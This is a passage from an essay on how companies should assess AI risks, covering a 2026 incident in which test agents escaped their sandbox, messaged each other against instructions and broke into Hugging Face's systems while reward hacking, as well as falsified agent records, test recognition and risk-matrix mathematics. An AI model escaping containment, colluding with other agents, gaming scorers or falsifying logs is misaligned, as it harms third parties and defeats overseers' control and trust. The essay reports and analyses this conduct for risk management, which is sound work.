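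Some evaluators already treat it as a practical problem that models may recognise tests or hide misbehaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR might worry more if a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

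### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that misaligned agents can affect real companies. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, and had reduced the models' usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part.

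METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for a way to get a passing score instead of giving up.

OpenAI says attempts to look up solutions online were a main cause of the incident, whereas METR thinks the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Either motive would count as reward hacking. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

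OpenAI thinks, but hasn't demonstrated, that the unauthorised communication began as "generalization from multi-agent training". It had trained models to cooperate on shared tasks, and some then cooperated where they weren't supposed to. If OpenAI is right, these models resemble the CoinRun agent, which kept a habit from training in a setting where it was wrong.

The two accounts aren't fully independent. METR took no payment, but its team spent only six days at OpenAI, relied on AI agents to read much of the material, and gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. The setting was also unusual, because few companies ask their agents to break into software. Still, the agents damaged another company's systems, and nobody had directed them to do so.

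### What ordinary controls catch

Companies already have controls that could reduce each of the four problems. The table pairs each problem with a control that seems a close fit, though a company would probably use several controls together.

| Problem | Nearest control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Human review of finished work | Cases where the score is good and the result is plainly bad | Shortcuts that look like good work, or that occur only in rare, hard cases |
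| Goal misgeneralisation | Access limits | Actions outside the agent's permissions, including unexpected ones | Wrong actions that the permissions allow, such as a refund where a safety warning was needed |
| Deceptive behaviour | Output filter | Threats, abuse and confidential data in a message | A polite lie, or a false entry in a record |
| Evaluation awareness | Supplier questionnaire | A supplier that has never checked for it | Whether good test results will hold in the buyer's business |

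Ordinary control testing assumes that the test doesn't change how the system behaves. An auditor can check the retailer's customer database by trying to log in without the second login check. If the attempt fails, it should fail on any other day unless somebody changes the settings. Staff, however, may follow the rules more carefully during an inspection, so auditors visit unannounced or examine old records.

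A company that buys a model as software may test it like software, but a model that can recognise tests is more like an employee than a database in this respect. Unannounced inspections keep employees from preparing, but unannounced tests may not be enough for models, because Li and colleagues' models could often identify a test from its contents.

The retailer's one advantage over its supplier is that it has real complaints. If staff review the cases the agent closed last week, the agent has no staged scenario to recognise. They should deliberately include some of the hardest cases and contact the customers rather than rely on the agent's notes. This review comes too late to prevent the first mistakes, so it can't replace testing before launch.

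The retailer's questionnaire could also ask which situations the supplier tested, whether the model seemed to recognise the tests, how the supplier counted cheating, and whether any outside evaluator had declined to reach a conclusion. The retailer would learn much more from these questions than from the usual "Is your model aligned?", which encourages the supplier to say yes. The supplier may not know all the answers, but saying so would still help the retailer decide how much access to give the agent.

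### A model the buyer can't retrain

A risk manager at a bank could reply that most of this research is the supplier's responsibility. The bank can't retrain the model, but it can restrict the agent, log its actions and switch it off. If the agent needs approval to send more than $1,000, the bank can't lose more than that on any single unapproved payment, whether the cause is a software bug, a criminal's instructions or a misgeneralised goal.

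This is a strong reply, and the developers' own evidence supports much of it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI's figure covers only one kind of behaviour, but it suggests that a model's surroundings matter a great deal. Anthropic likewise advises companies to require human approval for irreversible actions, limit an agent's information to what the people it deals with need to know, and be careful with strongly worded goals.

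Any risk manager would recognise some of OpenAI's failures. An internal team noticed signs of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant those signs were. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. None of this requires a theory of misalignment, and banks have long had similar procedures for fraud.

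The cause still affects how well a control works. A payment limit will stop an agent that makes a mistake, but an agent looking for a way to reach its goal may also look for a gap in the limit. The isolated environment held in Gui's experiment, while agents at OpenAI escaped from theirs by combining several previously unknown weaknesses. METR also found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the agent records it evaluated, so a company should keep its logs where the agent can't change them and compare them with what actually happened.

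Knowing the cause can also suggest cheaper controls. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on their message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. An agent with no acceptable way to give up may keep trying worse options, so the retailer could let its complaints agent pass difficult cases to a person without losing reward. This costs almost nothing, but someone who thinks of the agent only as software with permissions might not consider it.

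### What alignment research leaves out

These experiments compare behaviour with what somebody intended, and they usually take those intentions as given. METR's catalogue covers actions that go against what the user wanted. If the retailer told its agent to discourage customers from claiming refunds they are legally owed, and the agent succeeded, the customers would be worse off, but the case would fall outside the catalogue because the agent did what it was told.

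Anthropic's study has a similar limit. When Claude Opus 4 leaked blueprints to serve its assigned goal, the study counted this as misalignment because it harmed the company. The leak rate was 84% when the goal was individual autonomy and 2% when it was to put ethical principles first. These results show how a model responds to a conflict, but they can't show whose interests should come first. Shareholders, staff, customers and the public could all have a claim, and weighing those claims is a job for an ethics board.

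Alignment research also mostly leaves out legal duties. An experiment can establish that an agent leaks confidential files in 57 of 100 runs, but after a real leak, the retailer's lawyers would need to know whose data it was, which regulator the company must notify and by when, and whether the supplier's contract covers the loss. A single leak of medical records could be much more serious than dozens of leaked marketing plans, though each leak would count equally in the percentage.

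Much of the measurement also comes from software work, partly because a computer can check whether code passes its tests. METR's time horizon describes coding tasks, and most of the real agent records Li and colleagues used come from coding sessions. An agent that completes 11-hour programming tasks half the time might do much better or worse with a grieving customer who wants to close her husband's bank account. The bank's staff know which customers are vulnerable, which errors they can reverse and which complaints usually turn out to be fraud. An evaluator at an AI company would have trouble designing a realistic test without their help.

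## Does the grouping help, or does it hide differences in severity?

Putting value alignment and advanced AI under one heading has some practical advantages. But when a company scores the risks, a frequent, mild harm can rank above a rare one that could bankrupt the company and hurt its customers. How much this matters depends on how likely the rare harm is, and estimates of that vary enormously.

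### The case for one heading

A biased hiring tool and an agent that exceeds its authority can have the same cause. If developers reward the tool for picking people who resemble past recruits, and the agent for closing tickets, both systems pursue a measurable stand-in for what the company wants. Someone who checks what each AI system is rewarded for could find both faults in one review. Many of the same controls also apply to both, such as testing before launch, keeping records and having a person who can switch the system off.

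A single heading also makes it easier to hold one person accountable. Many companies already struggle with unclear ownership, and splitting a category could make this worse. If an agent ignores its permissions mostly when dealing with one group of customers, a fairness team and a security team could each assume the other is handling the problem.

A shared owner may also notice small harms adding up, which is how Kasirzadeh thinks an existential catastrophe could develop. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, cite research on a similar pattern in industrial accidents, where staff gradually accepted lower safety standards before a major failure. If an agent opens a file it shouldn't have, even without doing damage, the incident is a warning about what it might do with wider access. Someone who tracks both minor incidents and feared disasters seems more likely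 to make that connection, although Murphy and Matthews don't test this.

The last argument for grouping is that a shared heading spares a company from choosing publicly between present and future victims. This is a response to the objection that concern about future catastrophes takes attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public debate about extreme risks, quotes an example of that objection, a *Nature* editorial's call to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

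### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 3,000 people split equally between the US and the UK in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

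Some participants read five headlines, each with a short text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the third experiment, everyone then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

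The warnings made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who read the warnings rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, indistinguishable from no effect.

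Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health make people more concerned about AI than messages about extinction do.

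The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. They don't show what happens in a company with a fixed budget, where money spent on containing agents isn't available for fairness tests. But they weaken one argument for the shared heading. If warnings of catastrophe don't make people care less about bias, a company can probably list the two risks separately without its staff losing interest in bias.

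Participants in the third experiment thought existential risks were less likely than immediate ones, but rated the potential impact of the two about equally. Some may have believed the impacts were similar, but a scale that stops at ten leaves little room to show that one outcome is thousands of times worse than another, and company risk scales usually stop at five.

### Two risks on one matrix

Many companies score risks on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. In a common version, staff rate a risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers.

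Imagine a software firm with $300 million of equity (its assets minus its debts). It sells a tool that screens job applicants and an agent that maintains customers' computer systems. It lists two risks under "ethics". The screening tool might produce biased results, which would cost $2 million to settle and correct. The agent might exceed its authority and damage hundreds of customers' systems at once, causing $2 billion of losses. All the numbers are invented, including the firm's scoring bands.

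| Score | Yearly likelihood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5% | Under $1 million |
| 2 | 5–10% | $1–5 million |
| 3 | 10–20% | $5–25 million |
| 4 | 20–40% | $25–125 million |
| 5 | Over 40% | Over $125 million |

The expected loss is the same calculation as the exposure for the retailer's data leak, likelihood times cost.

| | Biased outputs | Agent exceeding its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly likelihood | 50% | 1% |
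| Loss if it happens | $2 million | $2 billion |
| Matrix score | 5 × 2 = 10 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Expected yearly loss | $1 million | $20 million |

The bias risk's score is twice the agent risk's, but the agent risk's expected loss is 20 times as large. The "ethics" category's average score of 7.5 doesn't accurately describe either risk.

### Four separate distortions

Coarse bands cause most of the distortion. A likelihood of 50% is 50 times as high as 1%, but its score is only five times as high. A loss of $2 billion is 1,000 times as large as $2 million, but its score is only two and a half times as high. The matrix therefore shrinks the ratio between the likelihoods by a factor of 10 and the ratio between the losses by a factor of 400, which understates risks that are rare and severe.

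**The capped top band** gives a score of 5 to any loss above $125 million. If the firm extended its scale in the same steps, $2 billion would score 6, and the agent risk would rise from 5 to 6. That is still well below 10, so the cap explains little of the error here. The cap would matter far more for a larger disaster, since a $2 trillion loss would also score 5.

Averaging the scores in a category hides any differences in severity that the scoring preserved. If the category also contained nine more risks like the bias risk, its average would be about 9.5, and a director who saw only that number would have no reason to ask about agents. Averaging is also wrong because expected losses add up. Together the two risks cost an expected $21 million a year, and about 95% of that comes from the agent.

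**Losses borne by others** go uncounted if the firm considers only what it can lose itself. Its owners can't lose more than their $300 million, so the firm counts only $3 million of the expected loss from the agent. Customers, lenders and anyone else who depends on the damaged systems bear the other $17 million. The firm's own loss could be even smaller if nobody makes it pay for the damage. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asked why the US wasn't charging OpenAI under its computer crime law.

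A firm that counts only its own losses also understates the risk from bias. The $2 million is the firm's cost, and the applicants the tool wrongly rejected may have lost much more. If the total harm were $20 million, the expected loss would be $10 million a year, half that of the agent risk.

Only one of the four distortions, averaging, comes from the grouping. If the firm moved the agent risk to a new "AI control" category but kept the same matrix, that risk would still score 5 and the bias risk 10. So the separate headings some critics want would help the board see the agent risk but wouldn't correct its rank.

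### If the agent risk is less likely

The example depends heavily on the agent risk's 1% yearly likelihood. If the likelihood is 0.05%, or one in 2,000, the expected loss is $1 million, the same as for the bias risk. Below that, the bias risk has the larger expected loss and the firm's original ranking is correct. But it would be correct only by luck, because the matrix gives the agent risk a score of 5 at any likelihood up to 5%.

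| Likelihood of the agent risk | Expected loss to everyone | Expected loss to the firm | Larger than the bias risk's $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | $3 million | Yes, on both counts |
| 0.2% | $4 million | $600,000 | Only when counting everyone |
| 0.01% | $200,000 | $30,000 | No |

The firm's expected losses from the two risks are equal at a likelihood of about 0.33%. Between 0.05% and 0.33%, the firm would have a financial reason to address bias first, even though the agent could be expected to do more harm overall. Better arithmetic wouldn't change the firm's ranking in that range, because the ranking counts only the firm's own losses.

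Expected loss also has a limitation, because it doesn't distinguish losses the firm can survive from those it can't. Over ten years, the firm would expect about five bias incidents costing $10 million in total. At 1% a year, it would have roughly a 10% chance of an agent incident in the same period, which would probably put it out of business. Many owners would pay more than the difference in expected losses to avoid that risk.

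The $2 billion is as uncertain as the likelihood. The attack on Hugging Face resembles the agent risk, since agents entered another company's systems without permission, but the reported damage was limited. According to Schneier on Security, the only customer data the agents accessed were five datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity challenges, and technical data about search queries. A software firm can't estimate from one incident during a developer's test how often its own agent would do this, or how bad the result would be.

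Murphy and Matthews describe how the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in an hour when a faulty algorithm made mistaken purchases across 150 stocks. They list this among the "high-profile ethical failures of AI systems", together with a hiring tool at Amazon that discriminated against women. Most people at a trading firm would call the purchases a software failure. If "ethical" covers both cases, a reader can't tell from the word how much money is at stake or who should fix the problem.

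### Cox's objections to risk matrices

The mathematician Tony Cox showed that such ranking errors are built into risk matrices. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, identifies four problems:

- **Poor resolution.** A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes.
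- **Errors.** A matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.
- **Poor use of money.** A company can't work out how best to spend on controls from the categories alone, because they don't show how much risk each dollar would remove.
- **Ambiguity.** Where the consequences are uncertain, rating them takes judgement, and two people may give the same risk opposite ratings.

The errors are worst when likelihood falls as severity rises. Cox calls risk matrices "worse than useless" in these cases because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that Cox's basic argument about ranking errors assumes that likelihood and impact are unrelated, and that a negative relationship between them makes the errors more common.

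For example, the firm's register also includes a risk with a 15% chance of costing $20 million and another with a 4% chance of costing $100 million.

| Risk | Matrix score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $2 million | 10 | $1 million |
| 15% chance of $20 million | 9 | $3 million |
| 4% chance of $100 million | 4 | $4 million |
| 1% chance of $2 billion | 5 | $20 million |

The matrix correctly orders only one of the six pairs that the four risks form. Tossing a coin for each pair would get three right on average. An ethics category that contains both biased outputs and runaway agents is likely to have this pattern, because it combines frequent small failures with rare and very large ones. This may be the best mathematical reason not to rank everything in the category by one score.

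Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. But Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, "strongly recommend" matrices to developers of advanced AI, even though they looked for techniques that can handle rare, extreme events. They value matrices for comparing and prioritising risks, and advise companies to combine several techniques, including Delphi, a structured way to collect and combine experts' forecasts.

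Both recommendations have some merit. Krisper's fits the bias risk well because the firm can count past complaints and settlements. For the agent risk, a quantitative method would still need a likelihood that nobody knows, and a figure such as 0.37% could make a guess look like a measurement. Koessler and Schuett's advice works only if a severe risk can get attention despite its low score.

A company that keeps its matrix can choose better likelihood bands. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes the UK's National Risk Register, where each band is five times as high as the one below, from under 0.2% to over 25%. On this scale, the firm's 1% falls on the boundary between the second and third bands. With no new information about the agent, its risk would score 10 or 15 instead of 5, which would equal or exceed the score for the bias risk.

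Sutherland and colleagues also tested how well people understand risk matrices, in two online experiments with 2,699 participants. People didn't always understand a matrix better than a short paragraph of text. When the scale rose in unequal steps, they did better with labels such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 than with 1 to 5. Such labels show how large the steps are, but the likelihood is still missing.

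### Observable factors instead of guesses

Murphy and Matthews try to reduce guesswork by asking about things that staff can check. Staff find out whether anyone has tested for bias, how varied the affected population is, and how many incidents there have been, rather than estimating how likely a bias incident is. The framework, which is meant for companies outside the technology industry, lists 64 such factors in seven categories.

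Some of the factors measure severity directly. "System autonomy level", in the "security and control" category, counts towards impact because an autonomous system can do more damage before a person steps in. "Remediation difficulty", in the "ethical and human rights" category, is how hard it would be to put things right. Both would be useful for the agent risk, so a company shouldn't apply only the factors from the category in which it has filed a risk.

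Executives can also check the factors. As Murphy and Matthews point out, a team that wants to launch its product has reasons to call the risk manageable. The team can easily defend a likelihood score of 2, but it would have more trouble misstating whether someone must approve the agent's actions, because executives can check the settings.

The method then turns these facts back into scores. As a rule of thumb, each relevant factor adds one point to a starting score of 1. Once an agent has four relevant impact factors, it reaches the maximum of 5, whether it can damage ten customers' systems or ten thousand. Murphy and Matthews suggest this formula:

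Risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

Control effectiveness is also rated from 1 to 5. If both of the firm's risks have a control rating of 3, the bias risk scores 4 and the agent risk scores 2, so the order doesn't change. If someone rates the agent's controls at 5, its risk score becomes zero, however large the possible loss. This is dangerous if the agent might find a way around its controls. The firm could avoid this by never allowing a rating of 5, or by recording severity before controls as a separate number.

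Murphy and Matthews say their framework still needs testing in real organisations, and they present the formula as one option. The observations are more useful than the score, because a board would learn more from "can change settings on 600 customers' systems without approval" than from the number 5.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

People who expect an AI catastrophe often support their view with probabilities. Hoes and Gilardi cite an older survey of machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive gives a figure of 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the same company, puts the probability of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*.

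Hubinger's figure is a little over 1% a year if spread evenly over ten years. That is close to the likelihood in the example, but a company can't copy it into its risk register because it measures a different risk. His estimate covers the end of humanity through any AI system anywhere, while the agent risk is that one firm's product damages its customers' computers, which could happen even if extinction were impossible.

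The Indian Express article argues that nobody can calculate such probabilities empirically, and that some of the people issuing the warnings have commercial interests in the rules. It adds that people can reject the prediction and still want precautions.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a more detailed case against the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over decades while people remain in control. In their view, a good probability estimate needs either a record of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. They argue that neither exists for AI catastrophe, and that this is why the estimates differ so widely.

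They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether its true probability is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers once gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements showed which. Research might similarly show whether the assumptions behind a catastrophe hold for real systems.

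Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they do, because companies give a system more responsibility only after it has performed well with less. If people told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, they would shut it down long before it controlled anything important. A system could hide its faults until it had more power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for with AI's help. They also think the main defences should be outside the model, in better cybersecurity and protected infrastructure.

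If they are right, inequality, job losses, discrimination and the erosion of trust are far more important than a takeover by AI. They would presumably worry less than most safety researchers about a register that ranks bias above runaway systems. Yet their discussion of misalignment explicitly sets aside "everyday cases" such as toxic chatbot output, which IBM lists under value alignment. So even prominent sceptics of catastrophe would list toxic output and an AI takeover as separate entries.

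Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have since clarified, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology (2026), they oppose what they call extraordinary government interventions, which tend to restrict activity before harm has occurred, burden people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the usual political process. They prefer resilience, meaning defences spread across society. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded to Hugging Face and similar cases, including one in which OpenAI's agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. They describe their position as a "middle ground" between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

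The attack on Hugging Face offers some evidence for each side. It counts against the argument about gradual trust, because the agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had decided to rely on them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* emphasises that OpenAI didn't notice for several days. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, expects the danger to grow quickly as models improve. But the limited harm fits the argument for outside defences. Hugging Face also had to defend itself with Chinese models because the leading American ones were too restricted, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that limits on AI can weaken defenders.

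The incident shows that the agent risk is real, at least in a mild form, but it is little evidence about extinction. It is still useful to a company, because the firm in the example only has to decide whether the chance of its own agent causing a $2 billion accident is above or below one in 2,000 a year, not whether AI could end humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that an estimate of that chance has no good basis either. But a firm that can't tell whether it is above or below that threshold has no grounds for ranking the agent risk below bias, and it should find out more before it gives the agent wider access.

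### A register entry that shows severity

The firm could fix most of this without a new theory of AI risk, by splitting the old entry in two, recording severity separately from the score, and assigning agent behaviour to an owner outside the ethics function.

| Field | Old entry | New entry: biased outputs | New entry: agent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | AI acts against our values | Screening tool rejects qualified applicants from one group | Agent exceeds its permissions and damages customers' systems |
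| Yearly likelihood | Not shown | 50%, from past complaints | 0.01% to 2%, staff judgement |
| Matrix score | 7.5 (average) | 10 | 5 |
| Severity: loss to the firm | Not shown | $2 million | $300 million |
| Severity: loss to everyone | Not shown | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Can the firm reverse the harm? | Not shown | Partly | No |
| Goes to the board? | No | No | Yes |
| Owner | Head of AI ethics | Head of the hiring product | Head of operations |

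The severity fields show the reasonable worst case for the firm and for everyone affected. The UK's register also uses reasonable worst-case scenarios. The case has to be reasonable because almost any product could lead to disaster through a long enough chain of accidents. Staff should be able to describe each step, from the permission the agent has to the system it damages.

The reversibility flag records whether the firm could restore what people lost. The firm can compensate a rejected job applicant and invite her to apply again, but she may have missed a year's pay or moved to another city, so "partly" is more accurate than "yes". When the answer is "no", the firm should have its main controls in place before launch, because adding them after an accident would not undo the harm.

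The board rule sends any risk with a total worst case above $100 million to the board, whatever its score. This keeps a low likelihood score from hiding a severe risk, and the firm can apply the rule without agreeing on a likelihood. The rule is precautionary, but it isn't extraordinary in Kapoor and Narayanan's sense, because it restricts only the firm that made the agent and works through normal company governance.

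The head of operations owns agent behaviour and can narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off. The ethics function still decides what counts as fair treatment of applicants, and it should still be able to object before either product launches. The two owners should also share one incident log so that both can still see a common cause or a series of small failures, which was the main advantage of the old heading.

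Across the likelihood range, the expected loss from the agent risk runs from $200,000 to $40 million a year. A director may find this frustratingly wide, but it shows that the risk could belong at either end of the firm's list. The range also helps with spending decisions. A control that costs $200,000 a year and halves the likelihood is worthwhile if the starting likelihood is above 0.02%, because it then prevents more than $200,000 of expected loss a year.

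### What a better entry can't fix

The firm knows no more about the true likelihood after adding the new entry. It can narrow the range by recording how often the agent attempts something it isn't allowed to do, but a count of small attempts is only loosely related to the chance of a huge accident. The agent might also not attempt the worst thing it could do until the conditions are right.

Recording a possible $2 billion loss in the register also doesn't make the firm pay it. Its owners can still lose only $300 million, and they keep the profits if nothing goes wrong. Outside the register, customers could demand insurance or limit the agent's access in their contracts, and courts or regulators could hold the firm's managers accountable for reckless decisions.

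A fixed limit also gives people a reason to stay below it. A product team that wants to avoid the board may lower its worst-case estimate to just under the limit, at $95 million for example. Second-line risk staff should therefore set the estimate, and internal auditors should check entries just below the limit. If the limit is too low, the board will receive too many severe risks to examine any of them properly.

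The method works least well for the danger the heading is named after. If a developer elsewhere loses control of a very capable system, the software firm is as powerless as the retailer. It could record in the severity field that everyone would be affected and send the entry to its board every year, but the board would have nothing to decide. The firm can plan for a narrower event, such as its supplier suddenly withdrawing a model, and make someone responsible for that plan. Against the larger danger, a single customer can do little more than choose its suppliers carefully and support sensible rules.
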